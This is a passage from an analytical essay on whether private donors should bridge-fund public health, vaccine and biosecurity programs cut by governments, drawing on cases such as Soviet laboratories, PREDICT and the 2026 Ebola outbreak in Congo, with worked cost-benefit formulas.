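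CEPI's money is enough to keep the trial going, but it is only 7% of what the US withdrew. The federal award would also have paid for buying the vaccine and developing other pandemic flu vaccines. CEPI's money isn't purely philanthropic either, since BioPharma Dive describes CEPI as a public-private partnership, and the US used to help fund it. Moderna is large enough to wait seven months for a new funder, but a small laboratory probably couldn't. The new funding did bring one improvement, as Moderna has promised a fifth of its production capacity for this vaccine to poorer countries at affordable prices in a flu pandemic.

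In an earlier trial of this vaccine in about 300 adults, nearly 98% reached antibody levels that researchers consider protective. The US health department, however, called mRNA technology under-tested and further investment in the vaccine unjustified.

The Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota is a different kind of case because it replaces expert advice. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) used to review the evidence on vaccines for CDC and recommend who should get them, but the health department dismissed all its members in 2025. The project had started that April with an unrestricted gift from Alumbra, a foundation set up by the widow of a Walmart heir, according to Axios' *Scientists mobilize to counter vaccine misinformation* (2025). An overview by the Vaccine Integrity Project (2026) lists completed reviews on respiratory viruses, hepatitis B shots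 at birth, HPV, and whooping cough vaccination during pregnancy.

The project's latest review, on flu, Covid-19 and the respiratory virus RSV, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in September 2026. Four medical societies drew on it for their winter recommendations, according to the American Medical Association's *AMA, Vaccine Integrity Project unveil independent vaccine evidence review*. These recommendations don't have the legal weight of ACIP's, but they give doctors a sound alternative to the government's advice.

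It is less clear that the Vaccine Integrity Project will be temporary. A court challenge to the changes at ACIP succeeded in March 2026, yet by September there was still no expert-led committee to take the work back. The nearest thing to an exit plan is a report, announced in June and due in late 2026, with options that future health officials could adopt (Vaccine Integrity Project, 2026). Most of the project's work also concerns routine vaccines, although people who can review flu vaccines quickly would be useful in a pandemic.

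The MacArthur Foundation's support for the Sentinel network is still the clearest example of a philanthropic rescue in pathogen surveillance. PRO decided against a comparable early-warning system for famine because it judged that only governments, or the international bodies they support, could take on a system of that scale and kind.

Few of these efforts gave dismissed federal experts paid jobs, but PRO did. A grant from the CRI Foundation covered its first staff costs, and six former USAID staff were running it in mid-2025. For months they extended their commitment one month at a time. The Vaccine Integrity Project plans to consult former CDC staff and ACIP members, which keeps them in touch with the work but doesn't provide a living.

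The federal AI institute doesn't fit this approach well because its appropriation never lapsed. A donor could hire testers who leave it and keep them together until a future administration wants them back. But the institute already struggles to compete with private salaries, so attractive donor-funded jobs might draw away staff who would otherwise have stayed.

### What the work has to be worth

A simple calculation can help a donor decide whether to provide bridge funding. The numbers here are hypothetical.

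Suppose a team costs $5 million a year, so a two-year bridge costs $10 million. Rebuilding the team later, if it breaks up, would cost $20 million. The probability that public funding returns after the two years is 0.4. If it does, the bridge has saved the $20 million; otherwise, the team breaks up anyway and the donor has bought only two years of its work.

The expected rebuilding cost saved is 0.4 × $20 million, or $8 million, which is $2 million less than the bridge costs. The bridge therefore pays only if two years of the team's work are worth more than $2 million. In general, it pays when

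V + pR > B

where V is the value of the team's work during the bridge, p is the probability that public funding returns, R is the cost of rebuilding and B is the cost of the bridge.

| Probability that public funding returns | Expected rebuilding cost saved | What two years of work must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | More than $10 million |
| 0.2 | $4 million | More than $6 million |
| 0.4 | $8 million | More than $2 million |
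| 0.5 | $10 million | Anything above zero |
| 0.7 | $14 million | Nothing; the bridge saves $4 million more than it costs |

The bridge funding would be worth paying for at any probability above 0.5, even if the team did nothing for two years. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed $20 million rebuilding cost, and real costs vary widely and are hard to know in advance.

Whether the bridge is worth funding depends on what the donor's next best grant would achieve. If that grant would save a life for every $2,800, as the Rapid Response Fund estimates its own did, then $2 million would save about 700 lives. A surveillance team could match that by lowering the chance of a pandemic that would kill 20 million people by about 1 in 28,000 over the two years. If public money didn't return, there would be no saving on rebuilding, and the team would have to match the full $10 million by lowering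 the chance by about 1 in 5,600, which is five times as much.

The rule doesn't account for the fact that the $8 million in savings goes mostly to the government, not the donor. A donor who thinks a government dollar does half as much good as one of their own should count the savings as $4 million, and the work would then have to be worth more than $6 million. The rule also ignores the possibility that the bridge might make officials less likely to restore the funding. If it lowered the probability from 0.4 to 0.3, the work would have to be worth more than $4 million.

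The biggest omission is the chance that the team would have survived without the grant. If that chance is 50%, the same $10 million buys half the expected benefit, and the team's work has to be worth more than $12 million to justify the grant. That is a higher threshold than if public funding were certain never to return. The worry is realistic, since PRO's researchers were surprised by how many organizations survived, and four of the ten malaria programs needed no help. A donor should probably check the organization's bank balance before trying to predict what Congress will do.

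Paying in installments lowers the expected cost of bridge funding. Suppose that public funding, if it returns at all, returns after one year, and the donor can then stop paying. There is a 0.4 chance that it returns and the donor pays $5 million, and a 0.6 chance that it doesn't and the donor pays $10 million, so the expected cost falls to $8 million. That equals the expected saving on rebuilding, so bridge funding breaks even without counting the value of the team's work.

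The right probability differs a lot between programs. It turned out to be very high for malaria campaigns, which the administration was willing to keep. It looks low for mRNA vaccines under the current health department. The Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress in November 2026 may improve the odds for programs that mainly need an appropriation, though it will do less for programs that have money but lack staff or permission.

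### Grants that outlast their purpose

A common worry about temporary grants is that they become permanent. When a two-year bridge grant ends, the donor faces the same staff and the same danger as at the start, and stopping is just as hard. PRO began as an emergency effort and is now a continuing initiative of the DIV Fund. The Vaccine Integrity Project finished its exploratory phase in July 2025, and more than a year later philanthropy still funds its reviews.

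Exit conditions help, but they have to cover the case in which public money never comes back. GiveWell checked monthly whether the US had resumed payment so it would know when to stop, but those checks would not have helped it decide what to do if the US had never resumed. For that case, a donor needs an end date and a plan for closing down, such as money to store samples and hand over data. Sharing the cost with other donors also helps. When a group of clinics in Sudan was about to close, the Rapid Response Fund offered 30% of the cost if other donors committed the other 70% first. They did, and the full $2.5 million kept 11 health and nutrition facilities open.

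Some critics think the grants should last longer. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Orth, Turitz and Sawady call for large, unrestricted gifts that last several years. They describe a community health group in El Salvador that used such support to attract and keep local staff, and has now lasted 22 years. Beaty's example from the aid cuts is Village Enterprise, an antipoverty charity that received $1.3 million through PRO. It also relied on an unrestricted $7 million gift from the billionaire MacKenzie Scott that had arrived two years earlier.

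A very short bridge grant may lose the staff it was meant to keep, because a scientist on a 12-month grant will probably start looking for another job around month nine. But a multi-year unrestricted gift is a much larger commitment, and it is better suited to an organization that the donor would support whatever the government did. For a team that belongs in a public agency, a two-year grant with a firm end date seems more sensible.

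### What the selection methods leave out

The rescue funds chose programs whose results they could measure. The Center for Global Development acknowledges that PRO did this and says PRO screened out most rejected projects because they had other aims, not because they were poor value. In a separate article, the Center urges foundations to consider sectors beyond life-saving programs.

GiveWell ran into the problem with a grant to ALIMA, a medical charity that supports hospitals and clinics in northern Cameroon. GiveWell's researchers spent a long time trying to estimate the death rate among refugees who kept moving, so even a good estimate would soon have been out of date. Maddox now thinks they spent too long on it, because several rougher checks already suggested that the program met GiveWell's standard. She expects to use such checks more often, including for work that affects a whole health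 system, such as managing medical supply chains. The same method could help with disease surveillance. A funder might check how quickly a laboratory identified its last five outbreaks instead of trying to calculate deaths averted.

Rough checks don't solve the problem of rare catastrophes, though. The Rapid Response Fund's 13 grants went to causes such as malnutrition, malaria, HIV, childhood vaccination and basic clinics. None was mainly for outbreak detection. A donor who can feed about 800 malnourished children with $100,000, as the fund's first grant did, will find it hard to spend that money on a laboratory that may never detect a new virus. The fund's choices were reasonable given its purpose, and its managers never claimed to be protecting the world from pandemics.

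Biosecurity funders would do better to run their own selection than to ask emergency funds to change theirs. PRO's starting list covered nearly everything USAID committed in fiscal year 2024, so it should include most of the cancelled outbreak work. A specialist funder could go through the same list and ask how long each team took to train, whether the team could detect an unfamiliar pathogen, and who might pay for it in two years. PRO made its selection in a few months with a handful of people.

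## What happens when capacity lapses

The case for bridge grants assumes that rebuilding a team costs more than keeping it. The earlier calculation assumed that a team with running costs of $5 million a year would cost $20 million to rebuild. If rebuilding cost only $5 million, there would be little case for the grants. Real figures are hard to find, partly because nobody keeps accounts for a program after it closes. The best evidence comes from the weapons laboratories of the former Soviet Union, the American virus-hunting program PREDICT, and the Ebola outbreak that has killed more than 6,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo since May 2026.

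Even a short gap in funding does some damage. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied people in American university laboratories whose National Institutes of Health grants came through late. In laboratories that depended on a single major grant, a gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that a worker would have no job in the United States by about 3 percentage points, or 40%. That is a large effect, given that the money eventually arrived. Still, a team doesn't disappear as soon as its grant runs out, since these figures imply that around nine in ten of these people still had a job somewhere in the country.

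### Soviet laboratories after 1991

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised fears that the Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy them. This became the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, often called Nunn–Lugar. Threat reduction now means any program that secures or destroys weapons, dangerous materials and pathogens abroad, or that employs the scientists who worked with them. *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Nikitin and Woolf 2014), a history written for Congress, describes how this emergency measure grew into a group of programs across several departments that cost about $1.65 billion in fiscal year 2013.

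The Soviet Union reportedly had the world's largest biological weapons program, with about 60,000 people at more than 50 sites at its peak. When the money ran out, many of the large facilities outside Russia closed and their scientists lost their jobs. Some scientists in Russia kept their jobs but went months without pay. The United States didn't begin helping to secure the biological sites until the late 1990s, and even then, according to congressional auditors at the GAO, Russia had not provided a complete list of the program's sites or staff.

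The clearest lapse was in the Soviet Anti-Plague System, a network of institutes in 11 republics that monitored natural outbreaks and kept collections of dangerous microbes. Moscow stopped paying for the institutes outside Russia, and nobody fully replaced the money. A decade later, the institutes had lost expert staff, many were in disrepair, and their collections had no proper security.

Rebuilding that capacity took a long time. By 2014 the American program had upgraded 39 laboratories in Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. It had also built or was building central laboratories for pathogen collections in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan. Congress had given the Defense Department about $2.1 billion for biological threat reduction since fiscal year 1997. Rebuilding the Anti-Plague System cost far less than that, because the money also helped destroy a biological weapons factory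 in Kazakhstan, decontaminate a test site in the Aral Sea, and set up disease surveillance in Africa and Southeast Asia.

There is no good estimate of what it would have cost to keep the old institutes going in 1992, so this case can't provide a ratio for the bridge calculation. It does show how long repairs can take. They were still unfinished more than 20 years after the Soviet collapse, and by then many Soviet-era scientists were retiring.

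### George Soros's grants to Soviet scientists

Private money did arrive quickly for one group, Soviet scientists. In 1992, after their government had stopped paying them properly, the financier George Soros set up the International Science Foundation to keep them working. It gave grants to more than 28,000 scientists. The basic individual grant was only $500, but that was more than many of them earned in a year. If every recipient got just one of these grants, the total was about $14 million.

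We know more about the effect of these grants than about almost any other private rescue, because eligibility depended on a formula. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) compared scientists who barely qualified with very similar ones who barely missed out. For scientists near the cutoff, the grants more than doubled the number of papers they published and made them significantly more likely to stay in science, and these effects were long-lasting.

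This is the best evidence that a little bridge funding can save a lot of capacity, but it comes from an extreme situation. Ganguli notes that other studies of science grants find negligible effects, and argues that the returns were high here because funding was so low. An American laboratory that has lost one of its three grants is in a very different position from a Russian physicist living on a few dollars a month. The study also measured published research, so it can't show whether anyone stayed to guard the freezers at a plague institute.

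Governments followed with larger sums. Late in 1992, Russia, the United States, Japan and the European Union agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to give former weapons scientists civilian research projects, according to Nikitin and Woolf. A similar center opened in Ukraine. Over about two decades, the Moscow center awarded $836.5 million, including about $220 million from the United States, and supported more than 70,000 scientists. That is roughly $12,000 per scientist, or 24 times Soros's basic grant, though the center was funding whole research projects and Soros was mostly trying to stop people from leaving.

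No one can say how many of those 70,000 would otherwise have sold their knowledge to a hostile government. The center's work in Russia ended because it lost permission, not money. Russia's president announced in 2010 that the country would withdraw, and the center prepared to move its headquarters to Kazakhstan. Most of the remaining projects in Russia ended when the agreement that let the Defense Department work there expired in June 2013, and no foundation could have replaced that agreement.

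Russian science as a whole eventually recovered. Many leading scientists emigrated in the 1990s, and thousands more left science altogether (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). A researcher who entered the field in 2005 recalls in The Moscow Times' *How 2022 Wiped Out a Decade of Progress in Russian Science* (2023) that only professors and senior researchers could then live on their pay. Ten years later, oil money had made science well paid, and large numbers of trained people had come back to it. The recovery took more than 20 years and needed an oil boom, and the same researcher thinks the events of 2022 undid much of it.

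### Cuts to threat reduction since the 1990s

Cooperative Threat Reduction had opponents from the beginning. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn-Lugar at 15* recounts that then-Senator Joseph Biden argued in 1991 that the program would be "assisting ourselves", while conservatives such as Senator Malcolm Wallop opposed it. Around 2000, Congress refused for two years to fund a plant to destroy chemical weapons at Shchuch'ye in Russia. Construction began in 2003 and the plant opened in 2009.

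Not every later cut was a lapse. Spending on threat reduction across all departments fell from about $1.65 billion in fiscal year 2013 to $1.59 billion in 2014, and President Obama requested $1.25 billion for 2015. One program facing a cut was removing weapons-grade uranium from civilian reactors. Officials explained that less uranium remained to be removed, while critics thought the program had become a lower priority. If a program has removed the last weapons-grade uranium from a country, its budget there ought to fall.

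Over the same period, funding for the biological branch grew from $72 million in 2007 to $260 million in 2014. Its share of the Cooperative Threat Reduction budget rose from less than a tenth in the late 1990s to more than 60% in the 2015 request. The branch also came to resemble a public health program, with training and disease surveillance in countries that had never had biological weapons, which made it useful for pandemics but unusual in a defense budget.

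In February 2020, the Trump administration tried to cut the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction program. *Budget Would Slash Nunn-Lugar Program* (Reif, 2020) reports that the Pentagon asked for $239 million for the program, a reduction of 36%, and wanted to cut its biological work by 37%. Defense Secretary Mark Esper said the savings came from efforts against "low-to-near zero probability threats". Another official said the department had compared some of the work with hypersonic missiles and decided the missiles were more important.

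The proposed cut was badly timed, because a laboratory in Thailand supported by the program had identified the first known case of the new coronavirus outside China on January 13. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Senate initially accepted the cut anyway, while the House would allow only 4%. Congress finally appropriated $360 million, including $225 million for biological work, which was more than the year before.

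President Biden then proposed nearly the same cut. *Biden Budget Cuts Threat Reduction Efforts* (Bugos, 2021) reports that his first budget requested $124 million for biological threat reduction, 45% less than Congress had just provided. The Pentagon justified the cut partly by saying that Congress had been so generous the previous year. House Democrats moved to block it (Roll Call, *Democrats to block Biden proposal to cut Pentagon pandemic warning system*, 2021). David Lasseter, a former Pentagon official, warned that a smaller program would help fewer countries and be less able to identify new diseases (Roll Call, *Congress is weighing cuts to the Pentagon disease-fighting budget*, 2021). Congress again gave the program far more than the president had requested.

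The most serious threat came in 2025. In March, the Pentagon told the agencies that deter biological and chemical threats to assess cuts ranging from 25% to complete dismantling, according to Lawfare, a national security publication. According to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon Cuts Threaten Programs That Secure Loose Nukes*, the agencies answered with options for cuts of 20%, 40% and 60%, and officials regarded 60% as a "red line".

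The program's appropriation has not changed on that scale. The Department of Defense's *FY2026 Security Cooperation Justification Book* gives the program's 2025 budget as $296.1 million and requests $282.8 million for 2026, a cut of 4%. Congress provided the requested amount in February 2026, according to a funding document from the Office of Management and Budget (2026).

The program received about $374 million in 2020 and has lost roughly a quarter of its budget in the six years since, before adjusting for inflation, even though Congress rejected the big cuts that made headlines. A donor who responded only to dramatic proposals would have wasted money replacing the proposed cut in 2020 and missed the actual decline. These documents don't show which laboratories or countries lost support because of that decline.

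### The MacArthur Foundation leaves nuclear security

Private funding can lapse too. The MacArthur Foundation, which later rescued the Sentinel outbreak network, was for years the largest private funder of nuclear security, supplying between a third and a half of the field's private money by most estimates. Around 2020 it decided to leave the field after an outside evaluation found that it was unlikely to reach its main goal on weapons-usable nuclear material. It gave grantees final transition grants and wound down its support over the next few years. Many grantees were still looking for new funders when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

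MacArthur handled its exit better than the US government handled the aid freeze. It gave organizations notice and money to adjust, and it could explain its reason for leaving. But no other funder of the same size took its place, and a think tank that has to lay off its arms control experts can't easily rehire them when nuclear risks rise.

The loss was mostly independent research and advice. Governments still paid to guard nuclear material. The Energy Department's request for nonproliferation in fiscal year 2027 is about $2.39 billion, 1% more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. MacArthur's departure is a warning for work that depends on a few foundations, including most private work on engineered pandemics and AI safety. If Coefficient Giving, the largest of those funders,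 changed its strategy the way MacArthur did, no organization could obviously replace its funding.

### PREDICT

USAID started PREDICT in 2009 to find dangerous animal viruses before they spread to people. The University of California, Davis led the work. Teams sampled bats, rodents and primates in about 30 countries and tested the samples for viruses from families that had caused human epidemics. Over ten years the program cost roughly $200 million. It found about 1,200 viruses, including more than 160 previously unknown coronaviruses, and it trained and supported staff in some 60 laboratories abroad, the Los Angeles Times reported in April 2020.

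The second five-year term of USAID's PREDICT program ended in September 2019, and the agency did not renew it. Fieldwork stopped, and the organizations involved laid off dozens of scientists and analysts. Three months later, people in Wuhan began falling ill with a new coronavirus.

On April 1, 2020, USAID gave PREDICT a six-month emergency extension of $2.26 million, less than a quarter of the program's usual rate of spending. The money was meant to help foreign laboratories test for the new virus, not to resume fieldwork in bat caves. In late 2020 USAID started a successor called STOP Spillover, led by Tufts University and worth up to $100 million over five years. The government therefore restored funding for this kind of work at about the same annual level after a gap of roughly a year, but with a different lead organization and focus. Any extra cost of restarting is included in the new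 budget but not listed separately.

There is little evidence for some commentators' claim that ending PREDICT left the world blind to Covid-19. PREDICT had worked in China for years, including with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and never found this virus. Three more months of sampling would probably not have changed that. Its trained laboratory staff are a better argument for the program. The Bangkok laboratory that found Thailand's first case seems to have had support from both PREDICT and the Pentagon, which would explain why advocates of each claim the credit. If so, it is also an example of how a second funder can keep a laboratory working when the first one leaves.

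Scientists had been arguing about PREDICT's approach well before it ended. In 2018, its supporters proposed a much larger Global Virome Project that would spend about $1.2 billion to find most of the animal viruses that might infect people. Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen, who study virus evolution, replied in Nature the same year that the plan wouldn't work. There are hundreds of thousands of unknown viruses, and scientists can't yet tell from a genetic sequence which of them will cause a pandemic. Holmes and his colleagues thought the money would be better spent watching for unusual infections in people who live and work near animals.

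Another objection is that virus hunting could be dangerous. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, has argued that publishing which viruses could cause a pandemic would give instructions to anyone who wanted to start one. USAID launched another virus discovery project, the $125 million DEEP VZN, in 2021 and ended it early, in 2023, after critics raised such concerns.

I find the critics more convincing on virus discovery, but their arguments don't apply to the laboratories.

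A technician who can reliably test for an unfamiliar virus is useful whether the sample comes from a bat or a patient. In October 2019, a donor could have paid to keep the best of the 60 laboratories staffed without funding more sampling in caves. Based on the emergency extension, that might have cost a few million dollars for the first year.

WHO carried out a rescue of about that size in 2025. Factal's *An uncertain future for global health* (2026) reports that WHO covered the shortfall when the United States stopped paying for the Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network, which costs roughly $8 million a year. The network kept operating, so nothing had to be rebuilt, but WHO had to find the money while losing its own American funding.

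### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

On May 5, 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a health district in Ituri, a province in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Four health workers there had died within four days. On May 15 the national laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). (Some accounts date the first positive test to May 14.)

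Ten days from alert to confirmation is not especially slow for a remote area in a conflict zone, and the bigger delay came before the alert. By the time the government announced the outbreak, 43 people had died, according to AP's *Ebola Outbreak Remains Out of Control in DR Congo* (2026). The virus had probably been spreading for at least several weeks. The encyclopedia article *2026 Ebola epidemic* (2026) mentions a theory that the first infections date back to January, but that is far from established.

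By November 29, Congo had 12,366 confirmed Ebola cases and 6,082 deaths, according to WHO figures in Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). Only the West African epidemic of 2014–2016, which killed more than 11,000 people, was worse. The virus has reached eight provinces, and Uganda, Kenya, Nigeria and France have also confirmed cases.

CDC calculates that this outbreak passed 1,000 confirmed cases within 40 days of the start of the response, compared with about 235 days for Congo's 2018 outbreak (Radio Generation, *DRC Ebola outbreak tops 11,000 cases, death toll hits 5,358*, 2026). This comparison exaggerates how much faster the virus is spreading, because the days are counted from the start of the response, when this outbreak was already large. WHO (2026) also noted in June that part of the rise in confirmed cases came from more testing. But a nearly sixfold difference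 is too large for these factors to explain fully.

US aid to Congo fell by about two-thirds, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $451 million in 2025, according to figures from the ONE Campaign, an advocacy group, in Semafor's *Ebola outbreak prompts scrutiny of Trump cuts* (2026). The group's North American director, Elizabeth Hoffman, thinks someone would have been much more likely to notice Ebola if the United States and its partners had kept their presence on the ground.

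Former officials mostly describe a loss of staff and speed. Truthout's *Trump Admin Cuts to USAID, WHO, Likely Stalled Response to Ebola* (2026) quotes two who spoke to NBC News. Nicholas Enrich, who ran USAID's global health bureau during the 2025 cuts, said that "what we've lost is speed". Daniel Bausch, a former CDC medical officer, said that former workers in US-funded programs had found other jobs: "Now they're driving a taxi in Kinshasa or selling fruit somewhere." The International Rescue Committee's director in Congo added that many health facilities lacked basic protective supplies because of the cuts.

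The administration rejects this. A State Department spokesman told Semafor that Ebola funding was continuing through a new bureau. The United States promised to fund up to 50 clinics, and CDC had about 130 staff helping in Congo and Uganda, according to Axios' *Ebola outbreak raises alarms about Trump's global health moves*. Uganda's health ministry said at the time that nobody in the US government had contacted it about treatment centers. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, blamed the slow start on insecurity and difficult terrain.

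### How much of the outbreak the cuts explain

Frank Pallone, the committee's top Democrat, said you can draw "a straight line" from the administration's cuts to the outbreak. But Tom Frieden, who led CDC during the West African epidemic, told a webinar in May that it was "simplistic" to tie the administration's actions to the late detection of the virus, though he also said that dismantling USAID, leaving WHO and cutting CDC's staff had delivered a "1-2-3 punch" to global health.

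On the evidence so far, Frieden is right about detection. Health authorities have missed Ebola for long periods even when American funding was intact. The West African epidemic began in December 2013, and nobody identified it as Ebola until March 2014. The fall in aid to Congo is also less informative than it looks, because the $1.4 billion covered all kinds of aid, including food. To show that the cuts delayed detection, an investigator would need to find a specific case, such as a clinic near Mongbwalu that lost its surveillance officer in 2025 and then failed to report the early deaths. Nobody appears to have published one.

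Two other outbreaks also suggest that the cuts alone were not enough to cause a disaster. Congo's previous Ebola outbreak, in Kasai province, began in September 2025, after the US government had dissolved USAID, and ended in about three months with 64 cases. Uganda had also lost American support, yet it stopped its part of the 2026 outbreak by July, with 20 confirmed cases and two deaths.

The Kasai outbreak differed from the one in Ituri in important ways. It involved the Zaire type of Ebola, which has a licensed vaccine, while the Ituri outbreak involves the Bundibugyo type, which has no approved vaccine or treatment. Ring vaccination, which means vaccinating patients' contacts and the contacts of those contacts, reportedly began only on November 30, with an experimental vaccine. There is also war in Ituri and neighboring North Kivu. Armed groups have attacked health workers and clinics,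 and fighting near one hospital trapped health workers in a maternity ward for more than 24 hours, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026).

The cuts could still have made a bad situation worse. A country with good surveillance might cope with a rare virus or a war, but not with both at once and fewer trained people. This is plausible but hard to test, because no one can observe what would have happened in Ituri if USAID had stayed open.

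The evidence that the cuts weakened the early response is stronger than the evidence that they weakened detection. Bausch and the International Rescue Committee report that trained people had left and clinics had no protective equipment when patients started arriving. The committee depended on American funding, so it isn't neutral, and neither source gives numbers. But one would expect to lose staff and supplies after the awards that paid for them were terminated, and those losses very likely affected the first few weeks of the response.

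By autumn, the main problems had changed. In October, Africa's public health agency, Africa CDC, raised concerns about more than $700 million in Ebola aid that nobody could account for. Health workers have repeatedly gone on strike over pay that is months late. The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jean Kaseya, called coordination between Congo and its donors "a collective failure". At this stage, a foundation could have helped a lot more by paying nurses directly than by sending more money through the same channels, which might have achieved very little.

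### What it cost to get the capacity back

Some of the missing capacity returned quickly. In the first six months, the number of laboratories that could diagnose the virus rose from two to more than two dozen. Responders also set up nearly 2,000 beds in 104 treatment and transit centers and trained more than 17,000 community health workers, according to a joint statement by United Nations agencies and Africa CDC in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). According to the statement, responders have brought most of the early centers of the outbreak, including Mongbwalu, under control.

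Contact tracing has not recovered in the same way. Health workers are supposed to list everyone a patient has met and check on them for 21 days, so that anyone who falls ill can be isolated quickly. More than 80% of new cases are still people not on those lists, and about two-thirds of deaths happen in the community. (AP puts the share of deaths at one-third, which looks like a mix-up, because Kaseya gives over 65%.) Money can buy a laboratory's machines and technicians in a few months, but contact tracing depends on people telling a stranger whom they have touched, which is a lot to ask in a war zone where officials have arrived late.

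The response is also very expensive. WHO and Africa CDC say they need $1.576 billion for the six months from November 2026. A surveillance network costing $10 million a year would pay for itself on those six months of response costs alone if it lowered the annual chance of an outbreak this size by about 0.6 percentage points. That seems achievable for a good network in the right place, though West Africa's example suggests that surveillance often fails where it is needed most.

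Little of that saving would go to a private donor. At the Rapid Response Fund's estimate of $2,800 per life, a donor could save 6,082 lives elsewhere for about $17 million. To justify funding the $10 million network, a donor who counted only these deaths would have to believe it would prevent an outbreak this size about every 20 months. This test is too harsh because Ebola also kills people indirectly. Frieden recalls that many people died of malaria during the West African epidemic because they were afraid to go to clinics. But even if the true toll were several times higher, the network would be much better value for a government than for a foundation.

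## Whether private money invites further cuts

A surveillance network can be a good value for the government but a poor one for a foundation. If the foundation pays for it anyway, the government gets most of the savings and has one less reason to fund the network itself. Many foundation officials fear that rescuing a program will keep it running for a year and convince lawmakers that it never needed public money.

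Private money could invite further cuts through two mechanisms, which need different evidence. One is direct replacement, in which a budget office sees that someone else is paying for a program and moves its own money elsewhere.

When donors visibly rescue one program, they make it politically easier to cut others, because the official who makes the next cut can say that donors stepped in last time and nobody got hurt. The foundation may never find out that it had this effect, since the next program cut could be one it has never heard of.

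### When a gift does net harm

The offset rate measures how much government funding donations directly replace. At a rate of 0.7, the government cuts 70 cents for every dollar donated, so a $10 million gift adds only $3 million in total funding.

Suppose the gift also sets a precedent that raises the chance of losing a separate $100 million program by five percentage points. The expected loss is 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million. The donor would have spent $10 million and left the two programs worse off by an expected $2 million combined, not counting what else the money could have bought.

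In general, the net effect of a gift is

G(1 − r) − qL

where G is the gift, r is the offset rate, q is the increase in the chance of losing the other program and L is the size of that program. Here is the result for the same $10 million gift and $100 million program, with different guesses for r and q:

| Offset rate | No added risk | 1 point of added risk | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
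| 0 | +$10 million | +$9 million | +$5 million | $0 |
| 0.3 | +$7 million | +$6 million | +$2 million | −$3 million |
| 0.7 | +$3 million | +$2 million | −$2 million | −$7 million |
| 1 | $0 | −$1 million | −$5 million | −$10 million |

At an offset rate of 0.7, the gift stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance that Congress will drop the program by three percentage points. With no offset, the limit is almost ten points. Nobody can measure a three-point change in that chance, so donors can always choose a value of q that supports what they already want to do, including zero if they want to give.

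The formula somewhat understates the value of a donation, because it treats the money that the government withdraws as worthless. If a health ministry moves $7 million from outbreak detection to clean water in response to a donation, the donor has unintentionally paid for clean water, which has some value.

Direct replacement also requires a budget that can still be cut. When the US terminated its contract for Ebola screening at Entebbe airport, its spending on the screeners fell to zero, so a foundation that took over couldn't cause further cuts. The danger for a cancelled program is that a gift makes later restoration less likely, because officials may decide against restoring the contract if the screeners are still at work. If a program still has an appropriation, such as CDC's global health work at $693 million, a budget office could respond to a gift by cutting that funding in the next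 budget.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

The classic account of this problem is *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a 1975 essay by the American economist James Buchanan, reprinted in the Independent Review in 2025. The biblical Samaritan rightly helps a man whom robbers have left half dead. In an article from FEE, a free-market education charity, the dilemma is what he should do if his help increases the need for further help. Buchanan's Samaritan would rather help than not, whatever the other person does. The other person knows this and has little reason to work, so the Samaritan ends up supporting someone who could have supported himself.

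A foundation facing a government cut is in a similar position. Suppose a program costs $10 million a year and the foundation values it at $15 million, measured against its other possible grants. The table shows what each party gains from the three possible outcomes, for a government that values the program at $12 million and for one that values it at $4 million. All the numbers are invented.

| | Government keeps paying | Government cuts, foundation rescues | Government cuts, program closes |
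|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to a government that values the program at $12 million | $2 million | $12 million | $0 |
| Gain to a government that values the program at $4 million | −$6 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Gain to the foundation | $15 million | $5 million | $0 |

The government moves first. If it cuts the program, the foundation gains $5 million by rescuing it and nothing by refusing, so the foundation pays. A government that values the program at $12 million can predict this. It gains $2 million by continuing to pay and $12 million if the foundation pays instead, so it cuts a program it would otherwise have kept.

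The foundation would do much better if it could credibly promise never to rescue a program. The same government would then be choosing between $2 million and nothing, and would keep paying. But the promise is hard to believe, because once the cut is made, keeping the promise means giving up $5 million of value and letting a good program end. The official making the cut knows that the foundation's staff will by then be reading about sick children and will find it hard to refuse.

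A foundation could make such a promise more convincing by committing its whole budget to other work years ahead, or by building a reputation for refusing, which would mean doing so a few times and taking the criticism. ProMarket, an economics publication, describes Buchanan's dilemma as partly about "strategic courage", which here means accepting harm now to change how others behave later. That is difficult for one foundation and harder for American philanthropy as a whole, because it consists of thousands of donors who have made no agreement with each other, and a government that hopes for a rescue needs only one of them to give in. The Rapid Response Fund alone had more than 1,300 donors.

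*Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to Buchanan's model and finds that the dilemma arises only if the Samaritan also minds helping someone who won't do their part. A foundation might resent subsidizing a government that can afford the program, but the more practical reason to mind is that it has other uses for the $10 million.

The case for refusing is also weaker for a foundation than for the Samaritan in Buchanan's story, because refusing would be crueler and less likely to work. When the Samaritan withholds help, he hurts the person whose behavior he wants to change. If a foundation refuses to pay for Ebola screening, the passengers bear the risk, while the official who cancelled the contract loses some reputation at most.

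### Gifts to public colleges and charities

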